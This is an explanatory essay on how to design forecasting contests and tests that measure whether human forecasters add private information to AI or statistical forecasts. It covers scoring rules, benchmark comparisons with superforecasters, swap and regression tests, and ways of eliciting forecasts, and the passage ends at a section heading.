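# Designing contests that draw private human information into machine forecasts

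## What people may know that a forecasting machine does not

Forecast elicitation is the practice of getting people to state what they expect, usually as a probability, through a contest, a market or a survey. Organisers have long used it to pool the judgment of experts and crowds. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on many kinds of question, so a human forecast is worth paying for mainly when the person knows something that the machine's forecast does not reflect.

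Suppose a factory buys castings from a small foundry. A statistical model based on three years of delivery records gives a 5% probability that the foundry will miss its next shipment. The plant manager would put it at 60%, because the foundry's driver asked for cash to buy fuel last week and the owner, who used to always answer the phone, has stopped answering. Neither fact is in the delivery records. If the manager is right and nobody asks for the manager's estimate, the factory won't learn of the problem until its production line stops.

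### Kinds of knowledge

The model's 5% is a machine forecast, which is a probability or other number that a statistical model or AI system produces without human judgment on that question. The delivery records behind it are shared information, meaning evidence that both the machine and the people have. The manager has also read those records, and part of the 60% comes from them.

The driver's request is private information, meaning anything a person knows that bears on the outcome and that the machine forecast does not reflect. Even information that anyone can look up counts as private if the machine has not taken it in. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI forecasting agents still cannot open some web pages that people read easily. It also describes an agent that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic PDFs, which few human forecasters would attempt.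 What counts as private changes with what the machine takes in. If the factory's software started logging unanswered calls and feeding them to the model, the manager's knowledge of those calls would no longer be private.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local, dispersed among people who each hold a fragment, so no central planner could collect it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi added that people know more than they can tell, a difficulty that better record-keeping would not solve. Tacit knowledge is private information that a person can use in judging a case but cannot easily write down. A manager who has watched a dozen suppliers go under may feel that another is likely to fail without being able to list the signs. Asking the manager only for a probability might capture that knowledge, which a survey with a box for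 reasons will miss.

People disagree about how much tacit knowledge is worth. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, agrees that language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from living, but has come to think this matters less than it seemed to. On this view, human forecasters often rely on judgment because a proper analysis would take them a week, and a machine that can do the analysis in half an hour doesn't need the shortcut. The argument is good where there is a long written record to analyse, but much weaker for the foundry, because no analysis of delivery dates will recover a remark that a driver made at the loading bay.

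### Scoring a forecast

Scoring the manager's 60% has to wait for resolution, when the outcome becomes known. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the foundry misses the shipment, the manager scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the machine (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90. If the castings arrive on time, the manager scores 0.36 and the machine 0.0025.

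The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, unlike with the Brier score. If the shipment is missed, the manager gets ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the machine gets ln 0.05 = −3.00. In practice, the two scores differ mainly on extreme forecasts. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but a log score of minus infinity.

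Both are proper scoring rules: a person expects the most from them by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. Suppose the manager believes the probability is p and reports r. The Brier score to expect is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term vanishes only when r = p, so managers worsen their expected score if they report a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. The plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. If the factory charged managers for that distance instead, a manager who believed 60% would expect a charge of 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r = 0.6 − 0.2r, which is lowest at r = 1, so the manager would do best to report certainty.

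The guarantee covers only people who care about nothing but their expected score. A manager who plays golf with the foundry's owner, for example, may have other reasons for reporting a particular number.

### When two reports are worth more than one

Suppose a second plant also buys from the foundry, and its manager notices rough edges on the latest castings. The two managers' reports will tend to agree, because trouble at the foundry alarms them both. If that is the only link between them, the reports are conditionally independent, meaning they are related only through whether the foundry fails. Among foundries that failed, for example, learning that one manager was worried tells you nothing more about whether the other was.

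Suppose instead that both managers heard the fuel story from the same driver. The condition fails, because one manager's alarm makes the other's more likely even among foundries that delivered without problems. Two such reports provide little more evidence than one. A person and a machine can overlap in the same way if both rely on the same delivery records. This is hard to spot, because a manager who has spent years reading those records may not know how much of a hunch comes from them.

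### Where the machines stand in late 2026

The evidence that AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters comes largely from two ongoing comparisons. One is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It mixes "dataset" questions, which a program generates from time series such as stock prices, with "market" questions taken from public forecasting platforms. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

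In an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that this gap had probably closed. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, showed no statistically significant difference in accuracy from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), and neither did systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute interprets the results as parity rather than a machine lead.

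Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports the October standings on the benchmark's index, a rescaled Brier score on which always guessing 50-50 earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI forecasters 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning a little over 61. Harford notes that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by assigning a probability of 68.9% to each of a list of events that all happened. Both people and machines are far from perfect foresight, and local facts could presumably remove some of the remaining uncertainty.

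The superforecasters in this comparison last gave forecasts in July 2024, on different questions from those the machines now answer. The institute adjusts for this statistically, but says the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the age of the human forecasts its main objection. The company adds that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and updated little, whereas discussion and revision are central to how superforecasters normally work. It also doubts the choice of questions, because some, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are very different from those its clients ask. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an obvious commercial interest, but nobody disputes how old the human forecasts are. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and no results from it seem to have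 appeared by early December.

The date of a quoted index score also matters. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, traces the drop to the rescaling, which depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.

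The other comparison uses new human forecasts each season. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a tournament series called FutureEval in which ten professional forecasters, its "Pros", compete against a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026 both sides forecast 99 questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

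The head-to-head score, which is based on the log score, is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the series.

| Season | Pros' lead over the bot team, points per question |
| --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
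| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means that the Pros gave the right answer about 22% more probability than the bots did (for example, 44% against 36%). A lead of 0.26 means about a quarter of one percent more. The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times in ten. The spring report's title, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), fairly describes both seasons. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as showing a large human margin, but it relied on earlier rounds that these two have since superseded.

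Individual Pros still did well in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten when Wilson ranked people and bots together. In spring they had taken nine of the top ten.

All this concerns ordinary questions about whether something will happen, mostly soon. After talking with Forecasting Research Institute staff, Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they still think AI systems are weaker than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how likely a market crash is if one party wins the election. According to Alexander, a proper benchmark is still some months away.

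### Accuracy and addition

Tournaments naturally compare forecasters' accuracy, but the decision to consult a plant manager should depend on whether the manager has information the machine lacks, even if the machine is more accurate.

A person who forecasts less accurately than a machine can still improve its forecasts. Suppose both answer many yes-or-no questions on which, beforehand, either answer is equally likely. The machine is right 80% of the time and always gives its favoured answer a probability of 80%, for an average Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better). The person is right 70% of the time, reports 70%, and averages 0.21. A contest judged on individual accuracy would eliminate the person. But if their forecasts are independent given the correct answer, the right way to combine them is to multiply their odds. This gives a probability of 90% to the shared answer when they agree and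 63% to the machine's answer when they disagree, which lowers the average score to 0.143.

Suppose an expert who is right 80% of the time takes the person's place, but reads the same records as the machine and reaches the same answer on every question. The expert is as accurate as the machine but adds nothing to its forecast, so the less accurate person is more useful. If someone multiplies the expert's odds by the machine's anyway, the forecast rises from 80% to 94% and the average score worsens to 0.18, because the shared information is counted twice.

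The ForecastBench data contain a real example of the two questions having different answers. On market questions, every participant in the main tournament, human or machine, could start from a price taken from the source platform ten days before forecasts were due. Dominus tested which of 527 entries beat the market's own accuracy. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for running so many tests. The closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. The July finding of parity therefore leaves real doubt about whether either side improved on the price at all. A designer needs a slightly different test, because someone can score worse than the machine and still improve its forecast, as the 70% person above does.

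The same data suggest that some of the machines' skill comes from market prices. The institute runs its own baseline models with and without the market price in the prompt. By Dominus's count, they score 51.5 on the index without it, hardly better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the market price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models are simpler than the ones at the top of the table, so the figures are little guide to how the leaders work. But a market price is largely a summary of what its traders know, so a machine that relies on one is already using private human information that somebody else paid to collect. It could not do this for the foundry's next shipment, which has no market.

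A designer who wants the manager's knowledge in the forecast can start by testing statistically, on past questions, whether people's answers improve the machine's at all. If they do, the designer must choose what to ask, whom to ask, and whether people see the machine's number before or after they answer. Payment can reward improvement on the machine's forecast if an outcome will arrive, but otherwise has to depend on other people's reports. A market is another way to pay people, though AI systems will trade in it too. The designer then has to combine the reports with the machine forecast without counting the same information twice. Researchers call the result a hybrid forecast, and programmes such as the US government's Hybrid Forecasting Competition have measured how much the combination helps. The same methods might also help in checking AI systems on questions where they all err in the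 same direction and asking another one doesn't help.

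## Testing whether people add anything to the machine

The person who was right 70% of the time was less accurate than the machine but still improved its forecast. This can happen even when the gap in accuracy is much larger.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent quantities, X and U, which both average zero and have variances of 4 and 1. For the foundry, X might be the part of a delay that past deliveries predict, and U the part that depends on the owner's current troubles. The machine reports X, so its error is U and its mean squared error is 1. A person who knows only U and reports it has a mean squared error of 4, compared with 5 for always answering zero. The person's report is much less accurate than the machine's, but adding the two gives the exact outcome.

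Averaging the two reports would hide this. The average of X and U is half the true outcome, which gives a mean squared error of 1.25, worse than the machine alone. So if averaging lowers accuracy, the organiser can't conclude that people know nothing. The organiser should test whether human reports still help predict the outcome once the machine's information is held fixed.

### Swapping forecasts between look-alike cases

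Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, hold that information fixed by finding pairs of cases that look the same to the machine. Suppose the foundry and a rival have identical delivery records, so the machine gives both a 5% chance of missing a shipment. The manager says 60% for the foundry and 5% for the rival, and only the foundry fails. Swapping the manager's two forecasts would make them much less accurate. One such pair could be luck, but over many pairs, forecasts from a person with no extra knowledge should be about as accurate after random swaps as before.

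The hypothesis under test is that the person adds nothing: given the machine's inputs, the outcome and the human forecast are independent. (In the earlier example of two managers, the thing held fixed was the truth. Here it is the machine's inputs.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of cases whose machine inputs are as alike as possible.
2. Compute the total error of the human forecasts on those cases.
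3. Toss a coin for each pair, swap its two human forecasts on heads, and compute the error again.
4. Repeat the third step 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled forecasts do better than the real ones, with ties broken at random.

The resulting share is, in effect, the p-value, the probability that someone with no extra information would do at least this well by luck. It measures the strength of the evidence that people have extra information, not how much they have, so with enough cases even a trivial amount gives a tiny p-value.

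Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with gastrointestinal bleeding. The machine forecast was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that uses nine facts about the patient. The human forecast was the doctor's decision to admit or discharge. They checked that decision against whether the patient later needed urgent treatment, died or had to be readmitted. The doctors admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have included 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with 99% for the doctors.

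The score, then, is at least as accurate as the doctors. But swapping the doctors' decisions within 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2 (p < 0.001). The doctors could tell apart patients whose inputs were the same. They might, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not among the nine inputs.

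In the other 956 pairs the swap changed nothing, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. With only 100 pairs, the count was 5 against 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so a smaller study would probably have failed to detect the doctors' knowledge.

The result covers every algorithm limited to those nine inputs, but a system that reads the doctor's notes might already have the missing fact. Nobody can list the inputs of an AI forecaster that searches the web, but Alur and colleagues point out that the test can use the machine's forecast instead. The organiser then pairs questions to which the machine gave the same probability and tests whether people can tell them apart. This version is also more useful for deciding whether to run a contest.

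The matches have to be close. If the organiser pairs a question at 20% with one at 30%, a person who just copies the machine will pass the test, because swapping their two forecasts puts the higher one on the less likely event. Using more pairs makes the test more sensitive but requires looser matches. When Alur and colleagues used all 1,808 possible pairs of patients, 265 of the pairs no longer matched exactly.

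### Groups that no algorithm can tell apart

Exact matches soon become scarce. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) later analyzed the same hospital data and found that the nine inputs split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Together, these groups are enough to show that doctors know something on average, but they are far too small to show which patients they know it about.

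Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, set out a method that uses larger groups of cases. The organiser first picks a class of algorithms, such as a list of existing models or all decision trees up to a certain depth. A group is indistinguishable to that class if, within the group, the covariance between each algorithm's output and the outcome stays within a small limit α. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) The cases may differ in many ways, as long as no algorithm in the class can use the differences to predict much. Within each group, the organiser fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the human forecast alone.

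Their main theorem says that in every group this line beats every algorithm in the class, provided the human forecasts track the outcome there. In symbols, for a group k,

(squared error of the line) + 4 Cov(outcome, human forecast)² ≤ (squared error of any algorithm in the class) + 2α.

If the human forecasts are unrelated to the outcome in some group, the line for that group is flat, so its predictions don't depend on them. Suppose instead that half the outcomes in a group are yes and the algorithms can do no better than forecasting 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If a person answers yes or no and is right 70% of the time, their answers have a covariance of 0.1 with the outcome. Four times the square of that covariance is 0.04, which matches the drop in squared error from 0.25 to the line's 0.21.

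A companion theorem turns this into a test for algorithms that answer yes or no. If the covariance within a group exceeds √(α/2), no algorithm in the class accounts for everything the human forecasts reveal about the outcome.

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, with eight leading algorithms and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were about as accurate as the algorithms. But for 148 patients (29.6%), all eight algorithms gave a positive result. In this group, the radiologists' answers tracked the diagnosis better than any algorithm's. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the group's healthy patients while catching 84.0% of the sick ones. An organiser can identify such a group in advance by looking for cases where the algorithms all give the same answer.

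In the X-ray data, the "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so a mistake that radiologists tend to share would look like knowledge. A second experiment avoids this problem because the actual outcomes were recorded. People looked at photographs of groups who had tried an "escape the room" puzzle and guessed whether each group had got out. The best set of human guessers was right 67.3% of the time, against 72.2% for an algorithm built from features of the photographs. Among photographs that the algorithm scored similarly, the human guesses still helped to predict which groups had escaped.

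Knowledge of this kind may not improve forecasts much on average. In the hospital data, the 2024 analysis replaced the 669 groups with seven that shallow decision trees could not divide further. The doctors' decisions still carried information within these groups. But on 724 patients held back for testing, using those decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, and the difference was not statistically significant. A rule that used doctors' decisions only for the one group where they helped most showed a clearer gain. It automated 86% of decisions and cut admissions among patients who didn't need one from 77.0% to 53.6%. But it also caught slightly fewer of the patients who did need one (97.4%, below the 99% that guidelines expect).

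### Adding the human forecast to a regression

A contest designer also wants to know how much people add, and for probability forecasts a regression gives a number. The organiser takes questions that have resolved and fits two models of the chance that the answer is yes. Both use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

- machine only: log-odds(yes) = a + b × log-odds(machine)
- machine and human: log-odds(yes) = a + b × log-odds(machine) + c × log-odds(human)

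The log-likelihood of each model is the sum of its log scores over the questions. The difference between the two, divided by the number of questions, is the incremental information in the human forecast. The constants a and b let the first model correct systematic overconfidence in the machine without using the human forecast, so people don't get credit for that correction.

The gain is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A gain of 0.09 nats per question means that the probability given to what happened is multiplied by e^0.09 on (geometric) average, an increase of about 9%. That would turn 50% into 54.7%, while a gain of 0.001 nats would turn it into 50.05%. On the scale Metaculus uses for its Pros and bots, 0.09 nats is 9 points.

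Adding a second forecast to the model never makes it worse on the questions used to fit it, even if the forecast is pure noise. With N questions, the gain from noise averages 1/(2N) nats, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. The organiser should subtract this gain or, better, fit the models on some questions and measure the gain on others.

The regression and the swap test work well together. The regression can miss knowledge that doesn't fit its formula, such as that of a person whose input helps only when the machine is confident. The swap test needs no formula for how people's knowledge relates to the outcome, but it doesn't measure the size of the gain.

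### What forecasters add to a market price

The largest published use of the regression test measures what forecasts add to a market price instead of to a machine forecast. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026, with about 371,000 resolved forecasts by language models. After the correction for noise, the models added about 0.001 nats of information to the price, and newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats. Vaticinus develops forecasting systems, but its analysis uses public data.

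The human figure comes from a single round in July 2024, in which 23 superforecasters each answered at least 20 market questions, covering 56 different questions in all. Pooling many people does not make up for having so few questions, because if one event happens to go the way most of them leaned, most of them look well informed at once. When Vaticinus Research compared people and models on the same 56 questions, the gap was 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. So superforecasters probably added something to the price, but the amount could have been small.

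Part of the superforecasters' advantage may also have come from fresher news. The Vaticinus analysis seems to use the market price that ForecastBench showed to forecasters, which was ten days old when their answers were due. The superforecasters' median forecast beats that price by 0.044 on the Brier score (0.087 to 0.131). Dominus used the price on the due date, on 57 questions from the same round, and the lead shrinks to 0.017 (0.083 to 0.100). The question sets differ slightly, but more than half of the apparent advantage could be news that the market price also reflected by the time people answered.

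Dominus's count of 442 out of 527 entries that did significantly worse than the market also uses the due-date price. Dominus describes these entries as losing to the price they were shown, but no forecaster saw the due-date price, which came later and was more accurate. Even against the price forecasters did see, most entries on the published leaderboard (204 of 273) scored no better than someone who simply submitted that price.

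These counts compare accuracy, so they don't show that the losing entries add nothing. Subtracting the price's score from every entry's doesn't help, because the scores of all entries on the same questions change by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In a July 2024 example from Vaticinus Research, the price beat all 130 model entries. The closest entry was a version of GPT-4o that had the price in its prompt, and it added nothing measurable to the price.

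A contest designer needs to know what people add to a machine's forecast, but both analyses start from a market price. People may add more to a machine working without a price, because the price already reflects what traders know. But a machine that has both the price and the week's news may already reflect whatever the superforecasters added in 2024. To find out, someone would have to run the regression with a strong machine's forecasts in place of the price, using human forecasts made at the same time. The superforecaster round promised for autumn 2026 would provide suitable data.

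### Running a pilot

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) amounts to a large pilot with the roles reversed. It tested whether four language models could improve existing forecasts by markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but adding the models improved those forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). The gain was close to zero on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and the models received much less weight where many people had taken part. This fits reasonably well with the Vaticinus result and suggests that a pilot against a weak reference will overstate what a contest can deliver. The organiser should run the pilot against the best machine available, with web search if the machine in the real contest will have it.

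The number of questions needed depends on the smallest gain worth paying for. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) shows that more accurate forecasts are not always useful. If the factory orders from another supplier only when the risk of a missed shipment exceeds 20%, a manager whose news moves the forecast from 5% to 15% has improved the forecast without changing what the factory does. In the paper's X-ray study, radiologists added a large 0.387 nats of information on average to a model's diagnosis. But when a false alarm was treated as five times as bad as a missed case, the radiologist's opinion left the best action unchanged in 97.4% of the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

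As a rough rule, the number of independent questions needed is 4 divided by the gain, in nats, that the organiser wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. A gain of 0.09 nats needs about 45 questions, 0.01 needs 400, and 0.001 needs 4,000.

Rare events require more cases than the rule suggests. Suppose 5% of shipments fail, and a manager raises the alarm before half of the failures and before 2% of the good deliveries. Those alarms provide about 0.05 nats of information per shipment, so the rule gives a sample of around 80 shipments. But only about four of those would fail, which is too few to base a decision on. Several hundred shipments would be safer.

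The questions also have to be about separate events. Ten questions about the same strike provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than ten. Tiwari and colleagues grouped related questions when they computed their margins of error, and a final check on 1,173 new questions was still inconclusive.

**Freezing the machine's forecast.** Before anyone answers, the organiser should save the machine's forecast for every question, along with the version, prompt and time. If the machine changes partway through the contest, the results don't measure either version. People and the machine also need the same cut-off for news. Otherwise, a manager who answers on Thursday may seem to know more than a machine that ran on Monday, even if running the machine again on Thursday would have picked up the same story. To match the cut-offs, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares each language model with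 the market price on the date the model's training data ended.

People should answer before they see the machine's forecast. Once they have seen it, they tend to move their own forecasts towards it, and the regression can't separate what they knew from what they copied. The effect can be large even for language models. Tiwari and colleagues found that a model's measured contribution fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072 on the Brier score, when its prompt included the existing forecast.

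The most common sign of a false positive is a gain that appears on the questions used to fit the regression but disappears on later ones. One check is to shuffle the human forecasts among questions to which the machine gave nearly the same probability, then rerun the regression. The gain should drop to about 1/(2N). If it doesn't, some of the gain comes from something other than knowledge of the individual questions.

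Organisers should also be suspicious of a star forecaster identified only after the results are in. If 20 people who know nothing extra are each tested at the 5% level, one will pass on average. Dominus makes a similar calculation for ForecastBench. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had a real advantage, about two would still look better by chance, and two did. It is safer to test everyone together first and then check any promising individuals on new questions.

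Finally, the forecasts may affect what happens. If the purchasing department sees the manager's 60% forecast, it may move its orders elsewhere, and the foundry may fail because it lost the business. During a pilot, the people who act on such forecasts shouldn't see them.

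## Choosing what to ask, whom to ask and when to show the machine's forecast

A pilot needs people's own probabilities, but these may not be the best thing to ask for once the contest begins. To arrive at 60%, the plant manager has to weigh three years of delivery dates as well as the driver's request for cash. The machine is better at using the delivery dates, and any mistake the manager makes with them affects the answer.

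### Asking for an adjustment

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking for a private information adjustment instead of a forecast. This is how far the machine's forecast should move to account for what the person knows and the machine doesn't use. The manager would answer "up by 55 points" instead of "60%". The adjustment then becomes an input to the prediction algorithm, so the organiser can apply only part of it. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) lists two alternatives: letting experts overwrite the machine's number, or merging two finished forecasts.

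The earlier example of a delay with two parts shows where the gain comes from. The machine supplies the predictable part, X, and the person has news of the other part, U, which has a variance of 1. Suppose the person makes random errors in reading the records and separate random errors in judging the news. Subtracting X from a direct forecast leaves U plus both errors, whereas an adjustment contains U plus only the error in judging the news. In either case, if the errors left in the answer have a total variance of v and the organiser scales the answer down to allow for them, the final forecast has a mean squared error of v/(1 + v), compared with 1 without the person.

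| Variance of errors about the records | Variance of errors about the news | Final error, direct forecast | Final error, adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Ibrahim and colleagues prove the same pattern in their own models. The adjustment gains most when people are inconsistent in how they use data the machine already has, less when they are inconsistent about their private information, and nothing when they are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and paid online workers supported these predictions.

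The direct question is better when people don't know what the machine has read. Suppose a local newspaper has reported the foundry's unpaid bills, and the manager wrongly assumes that an AI forecaster with web search missed the story. If the manager adjusts the machine's forecast for the story, it is counted twice. A direct forecast doesn't require the manager to guess what the machine knows, because the organiser can estimate the overlap afterwards from past questions. It also suits tacit knowledge, because the manager doesn't have to work out how much of a hunch comes from the records. Its meaning stays the same if the organiser later switches to another machine.

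### When to show the machine's number

People find it hard to give an adjustment such as "up by 55 points" without knowing the starting number, but showing them the machine's forecast changes what they report.

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, describe a habit they call naive advice weighting. People average their own forecast with the machine's, using the same weights whether or not they have private information. A manager who always gives both forecasts equal weight would turn 60% and 5% into 32.5% for the foundry, which wastes much of what the manager knows. For another supplier, about which the manager has no news but would guess 25%, averaging moves the machine's 5% to 15% for no good reason. In an online experiment, participants who had an algorithm's predictions forecast demand for 20 products, and this habit raised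 their error by 20% to 61%.

Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how the algorithm worked. Steering them to depart from the algorithm only because of private information cut their error by 34%. This second remedy is close to the private information adjustment, except that the person makes the change, so it gives a rough idea of how much the wording of the question can matter.

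Even people who have already committed to an answer move a long way once they see advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which they moved 39% of the way towards the advice on average. In the experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants' final forecasts reflected a weight of 0.65 on a company's AI system, and 0.55 on either a personal AI or a human expert. The forecasts became more accurate on average, which is good for someone who will act on their own forecast but less useful to an organiser who already has the machine forecast. If a manager whose own forecast is 60% puts a weight of 0.55 on the machine's 5%, the manager's forecast falls to about 30%. Averaging that with the machine's 5% gives the organiser 17%, which loses most of the manager's private information.

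Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested whether to show the machine's forecast every time. Their 1,096 participants each estimated the risk that 50 criminal defendants would break their release terms. Those who received advice always gave their own estimate first. Converted to Brier scores (lower is better), the main results were:

| When participants saw the machine's forecast | Brier score of final forecasts |
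| --- | --- |
| Never | 0.281 |
| After every estimate | 0.230 |
| Only when a second model predicted that it would help | 0.219 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.175 |

The machine alone scored about 0.20. The last row requires knowing the outcomes, so no real system could match it, but it shows how much harm badly timed advice does. In data from an earlier experiment, Noti and Chen found that people's first estimates beat the machine's 36% of the time, and that seeing the machine's forecast made 32% of those better estimates worse. The participants had much the same case descriptions as the machine, so these experiments measure how well people use advice more than how much private information remains in their estimates after they see it.

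Assisted people often do worse than the machine alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, cite a review in which assisted people performed best in only 16 of 53 articles. In their own hiring experiment, people made the best decisions with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when unsure. They beat both unassisted people and the best algorithm on its own. In a study of fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found it best to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and send the rest to people. Also showing those people the AI's forecast added almost nothing.

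So if the organiser is going to combine the forecasts by formula, people should still answer before they see the machine's number, as in a pilot. They can see a list of what the machine has read, but a pilot should check that the list works alone, because the participants who benefited from such a list also saw the algorithm's predictions. Once the first answer is saved, showing the number and asking again does little harm, and a manager startled by 5% may remember the unanswered phone calls. The organiser should keep both answers and, if unsure, can randomise who sees the machine's output, as the trial in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) did.

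A contest can also ask for an adjustment without revealing the machine's forecast, by giving everyone the same made-up starting point: "Suppose a model gave this shipment a 10% chance of being missed. Given only what you know beyond the records, what would you change that to?" If the manager says 75%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:1, a factor of 27. Multiplying the odds of the machine's real forecast by 27 turns 5% into 59%. This works only if the private information is conditionally independent of what the machine has read. This version needs a pilot too, because the research on adjustments concerned quantities rather than probabilities.

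### Letting people work with the model

Some organisers will want people to discuss a question with an AI system instead of just seeing its forecast. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, reports a pilot on 30 live questions from Polymarket. The main study put 78 adults into teams of three, and 14 of the 26 teams had access to one of four language models. Team members conferred but entered their own forecasts. Ming then sorted the people with AI access into three groups by how they had used it. Scores here are Brier scores times 100, so always answering 50% scores 25.

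| Forecasters | Number of people | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| "Automators", who adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the model to confirm a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | n/a | 5.5 |
| Market price | n/a | 3.5 |

The people with AI access averaged about 13.6, barely better than those without. Ming's summary describes the automators as matching the model, but they did worse than the weakest of the four models did alone (7.1). The validators did worse than if they had guessed 50% every time. They seem to have used the model to become surer of what they already thought.

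The cyborgs' 3.8 is weak evidence, though it is the attractive number. There were only nine cyborgs, possibly from as few as three teams, and Ming classified them afterwards, so their style may not have caused their accuracy. The study also didn't control when people answered relative to the market price, and because the contracts were live, participants could have looked the price up. Ming presents the work as a pilot for a larger, preregistered study.

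A separate group of 30 worked with a small model that Ming had retuned to ask questions and withhold answers. Thirty percent became cyborgs, compared with 21% in the main study. But the would-be automators scored only 14.9, and nearly everyone disliked the model. An organiser who wants private information might still prefer this model, since anyone who can run a model directly gains nothing from an automator's copied answer.

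The larger trial, *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), gave 991 people six forecasting questions and one of three assistants. The first gave advice in the style of a superforecaster. The second was deliberately poor, being overconfident and inclined to ignore base rates (how often such events usually happen). The control group's assistant was a less advanced model that gave no numerical forecasts. The first two assistants each improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. Without one outlier question, the gain was 41% for the superforecaster-style assistant and 29% for the poor one.

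Bad advice helped a surprising amount. Perhaps people discounted the overconfidence and used the rest, or any discussion of numbers made them think harder. With six questions, it's hard to tell. The trial shows that an assistant can make people more accurate, but it compared them with people who had a weaker assistant. An organiser needs to know whether the assisted forecasts beat the assistant's own.

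### Numbers, reasons and facts

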